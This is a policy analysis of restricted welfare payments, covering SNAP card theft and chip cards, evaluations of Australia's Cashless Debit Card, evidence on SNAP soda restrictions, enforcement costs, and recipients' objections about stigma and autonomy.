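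Some thieves turn stolen benefits into money without buying any goods. GAO's *SNAP EBT Card Security* (September 2025) describes people who program a card terminal with the identification number of a real SNAP store and pay themselves from stolen accounts. A state official reported that one thief took $60,000 this way in a single morning. As in trafficking, the transactions appear in the payment system as food sales, but here neither the store nor the cardholder has agreed to them.

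Thieves often get the card data by skimming:

1. They attach a device to a shop's card terminal. It copies the data on the magnetic stripe of each card and records the PIN.
2. They write the data onto a blank card, which the terminal can't distinguish from the original.
3. They wait until the state loads the month's benefits.
4. They spend the money before the holder goes shopping.

Thieves can also trick people into giving up their details by phone or text, or use software to guess PINs on shopping websites. In a February 2026 survey by Propel (2026), a company whose app lets people check their benefit balances, 57 percent of victims said the latest theft had happened on the day their benefits arrived. *How SNAP Theft Happens* (Garibay and Hager, 2026) describes a mother in Beaumont, Texas, whose card was refused at the supermarket the day after she received $530. Her account showed purchases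 in Illinois, Minnesota and California. The state agency told her it could not replace the money.

### How much thieves take

ProPublica reports that thieves stole $470 million from SNAP recipients in 2025, affecting more than 990,000 households. That is about half a percent of SNAP benefits, or roughly $475 per household. ProPublica used data from Propel because the federal government no longer tracks these thefts. Propel's own total is higher, at about $607 million, but it covers everyone who receives benefits on an EBT card, including recipients of cash aid. This may account for some of the difference, though neither source reconciles the two numbers.

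Propel starts with users' reports of purchases they don't recognize. When a retailer attracts an unusual number of reports, Propel treats every transaction there as fraudulent for as long as the high rate lasts. It then scales up the result, because only about one SNAP household in four uses the app and more than 20 states don't supply retailers' names. This method counts some honest purchases at those shops as fraud and misses thefts that nobody reports. Propel also assumes that thieves steal from non-users, and from people in states without the data, about as often as they steal from everyone else. Its estimate is the best available for 2025, but it could easily be far too high or far too low.

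The survey is a worse guide to how common theft is. Eighteen percent of its respondents had lost benefits in the past year, but 990,000 households is about 4 percent of those on SNAP in an average month. Propel surveyed its own users and did not weight the answers, and people who have lost money are probably more willing to answer questions about theft.

Government figures are lower because they count only approved claims. Between October 2022 and December 2024, states used federal money to replace over $320 million in stolen benefits for nearly 679,000 households. GAO notes that this total excludes people who did not know they could claim, and that a household could claim only twice a year. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Food and Nutrition Service Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program/Electronic Benefits Transfer* (2026) used these claims to forecast $233 million in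 losses for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 combined. If Propel's data are roughly right, thieves took twice that amount in 2025 alone.

ProPublica compares the thefts with $64 million a year in confirmed fraud by recipients, about 0.08 percent of benefits. This is lopsided because it sets an estimate of all theft against only the fraud that states have proved. Nobody has an estimate of resale for SNAP either, and the $64 million can't serve as one because it also includes fraud by people who lied to qualify.

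### The missing chip

A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a copy works as well as the original. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so a thief who records one can't reuse it. US credit and debit cards have had chips for over a decade, but the technical standards for using them in SNAP did not exist until August 2024. California was the first state to issue chip cards and had replaced all its old cards by the end of April 2025.

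SNAP was slower to adopt chip cards partly because of who pays for a theft. Federal law limits how much a debit card holder can lose to unauthorized purchases. The Federal Reserve planned to extend this protection to benefit cards in the 1990s, but state and local governments objected to the cost, and Congress exempted the cards in 1996. In 2015, the major debit networks made shops liable for fraud if a customer had a chip card and the shop's terminal couldn't read the chip, which led many shops to upgrade. GAO says SNAP retailers generally face no such liability. Federal replacement of stolen benefits ended on 20 December 2024, so cardholders now bear the loss unless their state pays, though they are the least able to find a skimmer or improve the card.

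In October 2026, USDA proposed requiring every state to issue SNAP cards with chips and tap-to-pay technology within two years (Hager, 2026, *After Millions in Stolen SNAP Benefits, Trump Administration Moves to Fight Theft*).

Chip cards probably reduced theft in California, but the early results aren't enough to tell by how much. In Propel's survey, 19 percent of 811 households there reported a theft in the past year, and 8 percent reported one since receiving a chip card. But California had finished replacing its cards nine months before the survey, so the two periods mostly overlap. If the answers were accurate, most of the victims would have lost money in the few weeks or months before their new card came. More likely, some people misremembered the date of an older theft.

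Chip cards still carry a magnetic stripe because some shops can't read the chip, and a thief can copy the stripe whenever the holder has to swipe. The chip also doesn't protect online purchases, for which a thief needs only the account details. It has no effect on resale or exchange, because the real holder is using the real card.

Another approach is to block purchases in places where the holder doesn't normally shop. Many states let recipients lock their cards or refuse out-of-state purchases, but GAO found few did. The companies that run the card systems said only 5 to 10 percent of recipients used their apps. Propel promoted these settings to its users during 2025, and the share with at least one turned on rose from 16 to 56 percent.

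USDA has planned a pilot in which states would block out-of-state and online purchases unless the cardholder chose to allow them. The block would have stopped the purchases in Illinois, Minnesota and California on the Texas mother's card. But only 53 percent of the victims in Propel's survey said thieves had spent their benefits in another state, so many thefts happen in the victim's own state. The block would also stop legitimate purchases by families who live near a state line and shop across it, until they learned how to turn it off.

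## Whether restrictions change what people consume

A card that blocks alcohol purchases may not reduce how much its holder drinks. The best way to find out is usually to compare cardholders with similar people who face no restriction over the same months. Neither of the two main evaluations of Australia's Cashless Debit Card could make this comparison for drinking, drug use or gambling, so both relied mostly on cardholders' own reports. The US evidence on soda is much stronger, because ten states restricted buying it with benefits in the first half of 2026 and the others did not.

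### What cardholders reported in 2016 and 2017

The Australian government hired a firm, ORIMA Research, to evaluate the trials in Ceduna and the East Kimberley. Its interviewers surveyed 552 participants in August and September 2016, and 479 in May and June 2017. Both surveys took place after the card had started, so participants had to compare their current habits with their memory of earlier ones. The Department of Social Services published these results for people who had done each thing before the card:

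| Before the card, the person | Did it less often, 2016 survey | Did it less often, 2017 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Drank alcohol | 25% | 41% |
| Had six or more drinks on one occasion | 25% | 37% |
| Used illegal drugs | 24% | 48% |
| Gambled | 32% | 48% |

Someone who went from drinking five nights a week to four counts as much in these figures as someone who went from five to one. The figures also don't subtract anyone who began to drink more often. Participants knew what the card was for, so some may have told the interviewer what they thought the government wanted to hear. ORIMA gave a similar warning about the drug-use results, which also rest on only 84 people in the first survey and 62 in the second.

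One question that did not depend on memory was about how often people drank. Among those who drank, 63 percent in the first survey said they did so about weekly or more often, compared with 38 percent in the second. The drop is large, but everyone in both surveys was already on the card. The card may have taken time to work, or something else may have changed in the nine months between the surveys.

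Official records were mixed. Poker machine revenue in and around Ceduna was 12 percent lower in the year after the card began than in the year before. This figure doesn't rely on people remembering or admitting how much they gambled. But it includes everyone who played the machines, not just cardholders, and a before-and-after comparison for one area can't separate the card's effect from other causes. Alcohol-related hospital visits also fell in Ceduna. Crime statistics showed no improvement, except for drug driving and public intoxication in Ceduna.

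ORIMA considered two other explanations for the reported changes. Both sites had limits on takeaway alcohol, but these were older than the card and fairly loose. In the East Kimberley, one person could buy 22.5 liters of full-strength beer, 4.5 liters of wine and a liter of spirits every day except Sunday. The trial also came with extra money for support services, but only 19 percent of participants had used these services, and the card seemed to have an effect with or without them.

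These are reasonable answers to those two explanations, but they don't deal with faulty memories or a wish to please the interviewer. ORIMA concluded that the trial had "a considerable positive impact" at both sites, which is more than its surveys can support.

### The larger survey of 2019

Researchers at the University of Adelaide carried out most of their work in 2019 and published it in 2021. They covered the same two sites and a third, the Goldfields region of Western Australia. They contacted 4,424 participants, received 1,963 valid survey responses, and held over 340 in-depth interviews with participants and others who knew the communities, such as service providers. They weighted the survey responses to represent all 6,039 participants from these sites. But they ran only one survey, with no control group, and they too relied on people's memories of life before the card.

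About 54 percent of participants drank alcohol. Of these, 45 percent reported some reduction since going on the card. A quarter drank less at a time, 22 percent drank less often, and 6 percent had stopped, with some people giving more than one answer. The published answers include no category for drinking more, so the question could not measure an increase. When asked directly whether the card helped to decrease drinking, about 12 percent of all participants said it had reduced their own. Interviewees were evenly divided on whether the card had reduced alcohol misuse in their area.

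The researchers concluded that drinking had fallen, but they could not attribute the fall to the card alone because other efforts to reduce drinking were under way at every site. In Kalgoorlie, one interviewee had noticed less fighting in the street but could not say whether the card or the police presence was responsible.

The drug results contradict each other. Across all participants, the share who reported using illegal drugs rose from about 6 percent in the year before the card to about 11 percent since. But at each individual site, the share since the card was below 6 percent and no higher than before. Many people also hide drug use from interviewers, and the researchers drew no definite conclusion.

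The results for gambling looked more favorable to the card, at least in the short term. The share of participants who gambled fell from 14.4 percent in the year before the card to 11 percent afterward. About 35 percent of the earlier gamblers had stopped, while 2 percent of the others had started. However, more than 80 percent of gamblers did so once a month or less, and most of the decline came from these infrequent gamblers stopping. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the card's effect on people who were gambling away their rent money.

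For crime, the researchers compared police records from the two Western Australian sites with records from similar places without the card. In the East Kimberley, recorded domestic violence rose by about 6.7 offenses per 1,000 people per quarter relative to the comparison areas. All four statistical approaches they tried showed an increase, though with different degrees of certainty. The domestic violence estimate for the Goldfields was close to zero. In Ceduna, they detected no effect on any type of crime tested, but the data did not allow a test for domestic violence.

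The increase in domestic violence recorded by police may not be real, even though the comparison group makes this look like the most rigorous part of the evaluation. Western Australia broadened its definition of domestic violence in July 2017, which could have raised the count more in some places than in others. Police may also have paid closer attention to the trial areas. The researchers called the results from the police data largely inconclusive. The data provide no evidence that the card reduced violence, which was one of the things the trial was meant to test.

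Both evaluations were public when the Australian National Audit Office concluded in 2022 that the department had not shown the card was meeting its objectives. That seems right, though the evaluations don't show that the card failed either. Many people said they were drinking less, and some of them probably were, but no one knows how many would have cut down without the card.

### A rule for everyone and a problem for some

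Most people on the card did not have the problems it was meant to reduce. In the Adelaide survey, between 10 and 20 percent drank at levels the researchers classed as problematic, depending on the definition. The card was already in force at the time of the survey, so the share may have been higher before. The 6 percent who had used drugs and the 14 percent who had gambled include occasional users and gamblers. Almost four in ten participants did not drink, gamble or use illegal drugs.

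Suppose 1,000 people are on the card, 150 of them are problem drinkers, and the card leads 50 of those to cut down. It would have helped a third of the people it was aimed at, a respectable result for an alcohol treatment. But a survey of all participants would show a change in only 5 percent of them, which other causes could easily hide or imitate. Meanwhile, the 850 people with no drinking problem would have to manage with less cash. A compulsory rule can therefore have a small average effect even if it works well for a minority, and it has to help that minority a great deal to make up for the trouble it causes everyone else.

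The Adelaide survey suggests that the effect may have been concentrated among heavy drinkers. People whose own drinking was high-risk had a 44 percent chance of reporting that the card had reduced drinking, either their own or that of people around them, compared with 23 percent for everyone else. These are opinions, and heavy drinkers have more drinking to reduce. Still, if the pattern is real, limiting the card to heavy drinkers could have kept much of the benefit while affecting far fewer people.

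### Food spending from benefits and from cash

SNAP restrictions don't affect a household's cash, so they should be easier to get around than those on the Australian card. If benefits stop covering soda, a household that also spends cash on food can buy soda with cash and use its benefits for other food.

Economists have tested this reasoning by comparing how much food spending rises with an extra dollar of benefits and with an extra dollar of cash. If money is fully fungible, the two increases should be the same for such a household. Hastings and Shapiro made this comparison in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (2018), using the purchases of customers at a large grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas explain in *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases* (2026) that all three of Hastings and Shapiro's approaches showed food spending rising more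 with benefits than with cash.

The size of the benefits does not explain this. In Hastings and Shapiro's study, 94 percent of recipients spent more on eligible food in months without SNAP than they received in benefits in months with it. So for nearly all of them, the restriction did not require spending more on food than they would have anyway.

Hastings and Shapiro attribute the result to mental accounting, the practice of dividing money into separate budgets according to its source or purpose. A family may think of its SNAP balance as food money and buy more food with it, even though it could shift its own cash to other purchases. Fungibility therefore poorly predicts what many households do.

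Hoynes and Schanzenbach found that the introduction of food stamps in the 1960s and 1970s raised food spending by about as much as cash would have. Hastings, Kessler and Shapiro later found that SNAP had little effect on which kinds of food people bought. These findings made it hard to predict what would happen if benefits stopped covering soda.

Early tests did not settle whether restrictions change what people consume. Harnack and colleagues ran two randomized trials, each with 200 to 300 households, of a benefit like SNAP that excluded sugary food and drinks. The first, from 2016, found no statistically significant effect on sugary drinks, while the second, from 2024, found a 40 percent fall. Random assignment allows a causal conclusion, but small trials can produce very different results by chance, as these two did. Two simulations, based on models of how shoppers respond to prices and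 budgets, predicted reductions of 15 and 22 percent.

Researchers were just as divided about the effect of the new state restrictions. Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed 336 researchers in economics and public health for *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (2026). Of these, 29 percent expected no effect, and 12 percent expected purchases to fall by a quarter or more.

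### Soda purchases in ten states

Two groups of economists have compared the change in purchases in the ten states that restricted soda by April 2026 with the change in the rest of the country. They used separate panels of shoppers who share their receipts.

In Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas's data, the average SNAP household's soda purchases in states with restrictions fell from 185 ounces a month in late 2025 to 158 in the first half of 2026. In the other states, they fell from 180 to 169. That 11-ounce drop is an estimate of how much purchases would have fallen without the restrictions, which leaves 16 ounces of the 27-ounce drop in the restricted states attributable to them. This comparison understates the effect because five of the ten states did not start their restrictions until February or April. The full model, which accounts for the different starting dates, gives a reduction of about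 24 ounces, or 13 percent.

Allcott and colleagues followed 15,261 SNAP households from January 2025 to June 2026 and found almost the same thing. Purchases of the drinks each state excluded fell by 12.4 percent, or about 34 cans per person per year. They published their analysis plan before they had any data from after the restrictions began, so they could not choose a method to suit the result.

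These estimates are causal provided that purchases in both groups of states would otherwise have changed in the same way. Soda purchases moved in parallel before the restrictions, which supports that assumption. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas also report a fall in energy drink purchases, but this result is much weaker because their test for parallel trends failed for energy drinks. Their estimates in ounces are less reliable than their percentages. The size was missing for 23 percent of soda items, which they counted as single 12-ounce drinks, and their households appear to buy only about a quarter as much soda per person as those in Allcott's study.

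A breakdown by type of receipt helps to show what shoppers did when the card no longer covered a drink:

| Excluded drinks bought on | Ounces per person per day in 2025 | Change due to the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts with a SNAP payment | 2.90 | −43.6% |
| Receipts without one | 6.01 | +2.7% |
| All receipts | 8.91 | −12.4% |

About a third of the drinks were on receipts with a SNAP payment, so total purchases would have fallen by about a third if households had given up all of these drinks and replaced none. Simple fungibility predicts no fall, because households would pay for the drinks with other money. The actual fall was between the two, as households kept buying up to three-fifths of these drinks with other money and gave up the rest.

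More than half of the drinks remained on receipts with a SNAP payment. These receipts can include items paid for in cash, so many people probably bought their groceries with the card and their soda with cash on the same trip. Some shops may also have failed to block the drinks. Drink purchases on receipts without a SNAP payment hardly rose, which suggests that people who didn't buy soda on a SNAP trip rarely bought it later.

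### Who cut back, and why

The two studies differ on which households changed most. Allcott and colleagues found a fall of 17.3 percent among households that did an above-average share of their grocery shopping in transactions that included a SNAP payment, and 7.0 percent among the rest. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas compared households by the ratio of their spending on unrestricted food to their likely benefit. Households with the highest ratio, which could most easily have switched to buying soda with their own money, cut soda by 18.5 percent. Those with the lowest ratio had a smaller drop that was not statistically significant.

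The difference may come from how the studies measured a household's dependence on its benefits. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas did not know what each household received, so they used the average benefit for households of that size. Their ratio therefore mainly separates households that spend a lot on food from those that spend little. Allcott and colleagues could see which receipts involved a SNAP card, which is probably a better guide to dependence.

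Allcott's pattern fits mental accounting, since a larger food budget on the card means the restriction can affect more spending. It also partly fits simple fungibility, because households that rely heavily on benefits have less cash to switch to. But simple fungibility can't easily explain why less reliant households also bought 7 percent less, or why Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas found such a large fall among the households best able to switch.

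New information about health does not seem to be the reason. In surveys taken before and after, the restrictions had no significant effect on how risky SNAP recipients thought soft drinks were. Besides mental accounting, the trouble of paying separately or embarrassment at the checkout may have contributed, and neither study can fully separate these explanations.

Soda also differs from the Australian targets in how many people the restriction might help. About 60 percent of SNAP recipients told Allcott's team that they drank soft drinks more often than they should. Households that were heavy buyers of the excluded drinks cut their purchases by 11.2 percent, and lighter buyers cut theirs by 15.8 percent. That difference could be due to chance, and the heavy buyers cut back by far more ounces.

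### From less soda to less sugar

Households that buy less soda may get their sugar from something else, which would weaken the effect of restricting only soda. In states that did not restrict fruit drinks, SNAP households bought 5.9 percent more fruit drinks and juice. The extra calories offset about 36 percent of the reduction in calories from the excluded drinks, or about 39 percent when sports drinks, energy drinks and sweetened tea are included.

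Allcott and colleagues found no significant increase in purchases of candy or sugary snacks where these remained eligible, but the candy estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large shift. They also could not detect a change in the total calories households bought. Soda purchases at fast-food restaurants did not rise, though the data exclude vending machines and full-service restaurants.

Nobody has yet measured an effect on health. Allcott's team used a model to predict that adult recipients would lose an average of 0.27 pounds if every state excluded all sugary drinks. The prediction depends on earlier estimates of how sugary drinks affect weight, many of which did not come from experiments or quasi-experiments.

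Companies that collect shopping data have reported similar falls, but their figures add little. Marion Nestle, who writes about food policy, quotes a New York Times report on Fetch, an app that rewards people for uploading receipts. SNAP households in its sample spent about 12 percent less on soda in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. This comparison has no control group, and soda purchases were also falling in states without restrictions. It also doesn't independently confirm Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas's findings, because their panel consists of Fetch users.

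There is even less evidence on candy. BeverageDaily's *SNAP restrictions are reshaping sugary food purchases* (2026) reports that sales of both candy and sugary drinks fell in states with restrictions, based on data from Ibotta, a digital promotions company. Neither academic study measured what happened to candy where states restricted it, so the causal evidence covers only drinks.

The evidence also covers six months at most. Allcott and colleagues found no sign of the effect fading in that time, but households may yet get used to paying for soda separately. The June court ruling created a test, since shops in Iowa, Nebraska and West Virginia had to stop applying the restrictions in July. If mental accounting explains the fall, soda purchases in those states should have risen again once benefits covered soda.

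## What enforcement costs and who pays

In the first half of 2026, SNAP households bought about an eighth less soda in states where benefits no longer covered it. To enforce the restriction, shops had to reprogram their tills, and states had to write definitions and answer questions about them. Estimates of the cost of this work vary widely, partly because each counts different people's spending.

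### Which costs belong to the restriction

The cost of a restriction is the money and time that the payer, retailers and holders spend beyond what an unrestricted payment would require. They spend some of this once, for example on building a card system or changing a till. The rest recurs while the restriction lasts. New products have to go on the list, new cashiers need training, someone has to watch for violations and hear appeals, and holders lose time on purchases that fail.

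Enforcement costs are easy to confuse with the ordinary cost of running a benefit. SNAP would need caseworkers to check people's incomes even if it paid in cash, so their salaries are not a cost of controlling purchases. The costs are easier to separate in Australia, where the government was already paying the same money into people's bank accounts, so nearly everything it spent on the Cashless Debit Card was a cost of the restriction.

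The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation and Performance of the Cashless Debit Card Trial* (2022) shows that much of this work is ongoing. The card issuer, Indue, paid local organizations to help people set up and replace cards. In two regions, community panels could change how much of a person's payment went onto the card, and officials ruled on applications to leave the program. The department also checked social media every day for posts about the card, most often complaints about a declined purchase.

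### The price of the Cashless Debit Card

According to contract figures from the Department of Social Services, Indue received one contract for A$2.87 million to build the card system and another for A$7.94 million to operate it. The first evaluation, by ORIMA, cost A$1.59 million. These sums exclude the department's staff costs, so they understate what the government spent.

The Australian National Audit Office puts the total cost for the financial year 2020–21 at A$36.5 million. The nearest participant counts are about 13,000 in June 2020 and 16,685 in February 2022, which give costs of about A$2,810 and A$2,190 per participant. The higher figure is probably closer, because June 2020 was the month before the financial year began, and participant numbers then fell for a while in two of the largest regions.

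The department also commissioned a report from the Centre for International Economics, a private research agency. *Cost-benefit analysis of the Cashless Debit Card* (2021) covers the first four regions from 2015–16 to 2019–20 and gives a cost of A$3,379 per participant. This is in effect the cost of keeping one person on the card for one year. According to a footnote, the analysis added up the participants in each year, so someone who stayed for three years counts three times. Keeping one person on the card for four years would cost about A$13,500.

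| Basis | Cost per participant per year |
|---|---|
| Audit total for 2020–21, divided by 16,685 people | A$2,190 |
| Audit total for 2020–21, divided by 13,000 people | A$2,810 |
| Cost-benefit analysis, 2015–16 to 2019–20 | A$3,379 |
| Audit total plus support services, divided by 13,000 people | A$3,660 |

The cost-benefit figure is higher than the first two partly because it includes the early years, when the government was paying start-up costs for few participants. The last row adds half of the A$22.1 million that the government provided over two years for services such as drug treatment and financial counseling, on the assumption that none of this money was already in the audit total. These services don't stop anyone buying alcohol with the card, so they can be left out of the cost of enforcement alone. They belong in the cost of the whole program, because the government funded them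 as part of it and they may account for some of the reported fall in drinking.

The program's financial costs in 2019–20 averaged A$6.64 per purchase. The Centre for International Economics also cites an estimate by Simes, Lancy and Harper (2006) that an ordinary debit card payment cost 80 cents. The program's cost per purchase was about eight times as high, but the comparison is rough because the debit card estimate is much older and the program's figure includes spending on officials and evaluations.

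Describing its 2018 audit, the Australian National Audit Office said poor monitoring had made it difficult to tell whether the card was cheaper than other ways of restricting welfare money, such as the older BasicsCard. Evidence that it was cheaper would have made these costs easier to defend.

### Sixteen cents of benefit per dollar

The Centre for International Economics valued the card's benefits at A$540 per participant per year, or 16 cents for each dollar of cost. Most of this came from less alcohol misuse. The analysts started with a national estimate that misuse cost A$1,062 per adult in 2020 in lost work, traffic accidents, crime and health care, then adjusted it for each region according to the share of participants who were high-risk drinkers. In the East Kimberley, 17.6 percent were in the two highest risk groups, about three times the national share, so they used A$3,141 per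 person there.

To estimate how much of this cost the card had removed, they relied on the University of Adelaide survey and assumed that the reductions in drinking people reported were real and caused by the card. This implied a fall of 15 to 20 percent in the cost of alcohol misuse, worth A$8.5 million over the whole period. Less gambling added A$2.3 million, and improvements for children added a little more. The total cost was about A$68 million.

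Crediting the card with the whole reported reduction probably overstates the benefit, since other efforts to reduce drinking were under way at the time. But local organizations told the analysts that people whom the card had helped were unlikely to admit it, and the analysis left out benefits with weak evidence. It also left out some harms, including participants' distress and the effect on small businesses. It counted the inconvenience of having less cash, but only as the difference in processing cost between cash and card payments. That difference misses most of the problem for someone who wants to buy a used refrigerator from a neighbor who can't take a card.

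Under other assumptions, the benefits ranged from 11 to 21 cents per dollar of cost. The benefits would have had to be more than six times as large to cover the cost. The survey is too weak to give a precise ratio, but an error of that size seems unlikely unless the card had a large benefit that nobody measured.

The cost was also high because the card covered many people who had no drinking problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 participants, the card led 50 problem drinkers to cut down. At A$3,379 per participant, the program would cost about A$3.4 million a year, or A$67,600 for each person who drank less. Most of the money would go toward restricting participants who had no drinking problem.

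The government paid nearly all the costs that the analysts could measure, but local shops bore some. In some communities the card terminals went offline for days at a time, and participants with no cash had to buy groceries on an IOU. The shop then risked not being paid.

The analysis was finished in September 2021, nine months after Parliament turned the trial into a program. The Australian National Audit Office concluded that the analysis had not clearly informed the decisions to extend and expand the card.

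### What retailers expect to pay for the SNAP restrictions

In the US, most of the known cost of the new SNAP restrictions falls on retailers. Three trade associations estimate that retailers would initially spend about $1.6 billion. *Study Cautions SNAP Purchase Restrictions Could Cost Retailers $1.6 Billion to Implement* (FMI, 2025) attributes $1 billion of this to convenience stores, $305 million to supermarkets, $216 million to supercenters and $12 million to small-format stores. *5 states to ban soda, candy, other snacks from SNAP recipients* (Aleccia, 2025) reports that the same study estimates recurring costs of $759 million a year.

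The associations surveyed their members in 2025, asking separately about one-time and annual costs (FRAC, 2025). These costs include technology, shelf labels and labor. No state had started its restrictions yet, so members were predicting what they would spend. They also had an interest in a high figure. *SNAP Restriction Waivers*, from the convenience store association NACS, says that SNAP customers should choose their own food without federal interference, and NACS has urged USDA to delay the restrictions.

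Retailers know their own checkout systems better than anyone else, and the restrictions do create work for them. NACS counts more than 650,000 food and drink products that someone now has to classify, and says that most states have not given shops a usable list. But the $1.6 billion is a total for the whole food retail sector, and only 12 states had restrictions in force in early November 2026, so shops have probably spent much less than that so far. Their actual spending in those 12 states would be better evidence than the survey.

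The burden looks heaviest for convenience stores. They make up about 45 percent of SNAP retailers, or roughly 120,000 shops, so an initial cost of $1 billion comes to about $8,300 per shop. In 2015–2017 they received 5.5 percent of benefits. If that share has not changed, the average convenience store now makes about $44,000 a year in SNAP sales. A shop that keeps 20 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods would need almost a year of those sales to recover the initial cost. Some owners might reasonably decide to stop accepting SNAP, but a survey taken before the restrictions began cannot show how many have done so.

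There is little evidence from outside the industry. Aleccia reports that USDA rejected earlier requests for restrictions after concluding from its own research that they would be costly and complicated. Most states now say they can manage with existing staff and money. Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton, who oppose the waivers, find this implausible and list the exceptions. Wyoming expects to spend at least $600,000 a year, Nevada expects to spend $3 million over 27 months, and Kansas plans to hire staff and a contractor. Wisconsin, which does not have a waiver, has set aside $3 million to pursue one.

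Wyoming estimates an annual cost of about $24 for each of its 24,800 SNAP recipients, while Nevada estimates about $3 for each of its 433,000. One likely reason for the difference is that a state has to write definitions and guidance however many recipients it has. States will also bear more of these costs, because their share of SNAP's administrative costs rises from 50 to 75 percent in fiscal year 2027.

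Enforcing the restrictions takes up shoppers' time. FoodNavigator-USA's *Food assistance bans poses $830M risk to soda, candy and energy drink sales* (2026) cites data from the market research firm Numerator that 23 percent of SNAP shopping trips in 2025 included soft drinks in states that have since introduced restrictions. If people kept shopping the same way, nearly a quarter of trips would involve a refusal or a second payment, and the customers behind them would also have to wait.

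### WIC and the health accounts

The cost of restricting what participants can buy is hard to isolate in WIC's accounts. The program spent $7.7 billion in fiscal year 2025. Food for 6.9 million participants at $64.71 each per month comes to about $5.4 billion, which leaves $2.3 billion, or roughly $340 per participant per year. The government spends at most this much on controlling purchases, and the true figure must be far lower because the money also pays for WIC's clinics, which many families would want to visit even if the food benefit came as cash.

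Shops bear other WIC costs that are not in this total. Updating the product list and keeping the required minimum stock are a bigger burden for a small shop, which has fewer sales to spread the cost over. A supermarket would stock eggs and cereal anyway, but a corner shop with three WIC customers may have to throw some of the eggs away.

For the health accounts, much of the cost is the time that employees and plan administrators spend on receipts, which depends heavily on the standard of proof. Under the sampling plan that the IRS rejected in 2003, the employer would have asked for receipts for 50 out of 1,000 doctors' charges below $150 that had not been proven another way. The IRS required all 1,000. If an employee takes ten minutes to find and send each receipt, that is 167 hours instead of about eight. Automatically matching copayments and repeat charges therefore saves much work.

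### The cost of preventing a dollar of soda purchases

A payer can compare restrictions by asking how much it costs to prevent one dollar of forbidden purchases. The answer depends heavily on how many people simply buy the same thing with other money. If C is the yearly cost per person, V is what the person used to spend on forbidden goods with benefits, and s is the share of those purchases that continues with other money, then:

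cost per dollar prevented = C ÷ (V × (1 − s))

Suppose every state barred sugary drinks from SNAP. We can use the retailers' estimate for C. A waiver lasts two years and USDA can extend it by three, so we spread the initial $1.56 billion over five years, or $312 million a year. Adding the recurring $759 million gives $1.07 billion a year, or $25.26 for each of 42.4 million recipients.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that average spending on sugary drinks is $210 per recipient per year. About a third of the drinks that states later excluded were bought on receipts that included a SNAP payment, so V is roughly $68.

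| Share still bought with other money | Purchases prevented per person | Cost per dollar prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 | $0.37 |
| Half | $34 | $0.74 |
| About three-fifths, as the purchase data suggest | $26 | $0.97 |
| Nine-tenths | $7 | $3.70 |

If recipients still make half of the refused purchases with other money, each prevented dollar costs twice as much. A payer that counted only refusals at the till would be making the first row's assumption and would greatly underestimate the cost. The third row uses the $26 fall in yearly spending that Allcott and colleagues predict for a nationwide restriction. In the Numerator survey that FoodNavigator-USA cites, 63 percent of SNAP recipients said they would probably use other money for restricted items. This also suggests that purchases would continue, although the figure is a share of people, not of purchases.

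The example may overstate the cost, because the retailers' estimate is probably high and also covers candy and other foods. But it leaves out government spending and shoppers' time, which would raise the cost. If the waivers ended after two years, retailers would have less time to recover the initial expense, and the 97 cents would rise to $1.40.

Nevada expects to spend about $3 per recipient per year on its restriction. If the restriction reduced spending by the same $26, the state would pay about 12 cents for each dollar of spending prevented, and its shops would pay several times as much. Shops may pass some of their costs on through higher prices, including to customers who have never used SNAP.

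Preventing a dollar of soda purchases may be worth more or less than a dollar. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Allcott and colleagues predicted that a nationwide restriction would produce benefits of about $1.1 billion a year. Of this, $336 million came from people drinking less soda when they already wanted to cut back. The other $800 million or so came from lower health care spending, mostly by governments, and these savings would take ten years to reach that level. The model did not subtract retailers' costs, which retailers estimate at $1.07 billion a year, almost as much as the predicted benefits.

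Recipients may lose overall, because a later version of the paper by Allcott and colleagues estimates the cost of the added stigma at $430 million to $660 million a year, more than the $336 million that recipients gained in the earlier version. If retailers' true costs are half of what they predicted, subtracting those costs and the stigma cost from the $1.1 billion gives a range from a gain of about $130 million to a loss of about $100 million.

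## Recipients' objections and the replies

Recipients complain that using restricted payments in public is embarrassing, and the estimated cost of stigma expresses that complaint in money. They also object that the rules take decisions away from adults, restrict people who never misspent anything, block purchases they need, leave them short of cash, expose their shopping to inspection and were introduced without their consent. Most of the numbers come from the University of Adelaide's survey of people on Australia's Cashless Debit Card. The US evidence here comes mainly from five SNAP recipients who sued USDA in March 2026.

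### Shame at the checkout

The University of Adelaide researchers asked participants how often they had certain feelings about being on the card. The table shows how many answered "sometimes," "most of the time" or "all of the time."

| Feeling about being on the card | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against | 75% | 76% |
| Embarrassed | 71% | 77% |
| That it was unfair | 73% | 77% |
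| More in control of their life | 49% | 30% |
| More in control of their money | 47% | 27% |

The three negative feelings were about equally common among men and women, at all three sites and in every type of household. They were also frequent; for example, 58 percent of all participants felt embarrassed most or all of the time.

Interviewees said that shop staff and neighbors recognized the card and drew conclusions about the people who used it. People in Ceduna called it the "grey card," after its color. One participant there complained of being taken for an alcoholic, a gambler or a drug user, despite being none of these, and said, "It's branding us, the card itself." The participant's granddaughter refused to take the card to football. Vincent (2019), in *Lived experiences of the Cashless Debit Card trial, Ceduna, South Australia*, also found that shame was a recurring theme in interviews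 with cardholders.

A payer could reply that the embarrassment comes from the card's design, and issue one that looks like any other. That would help, but recipients could still be embarrassed when a purchase is refused in front of other customers. A SNAP card already identifies its holder as a recipient, so a soda restriction adds only the embarrassment of the refusal or of paying separately. That embarrassment may be part of the reason soda purchases fell. If so, a payer that counts the fall as a benefit should also count the embarrassment as a harm.

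### Choices for adults to make

Many people object to the restriction even if it would improve their spending. One interviewee in Ceduna said of cardholders, "yes they do make wrong decisions, but don't we all?"

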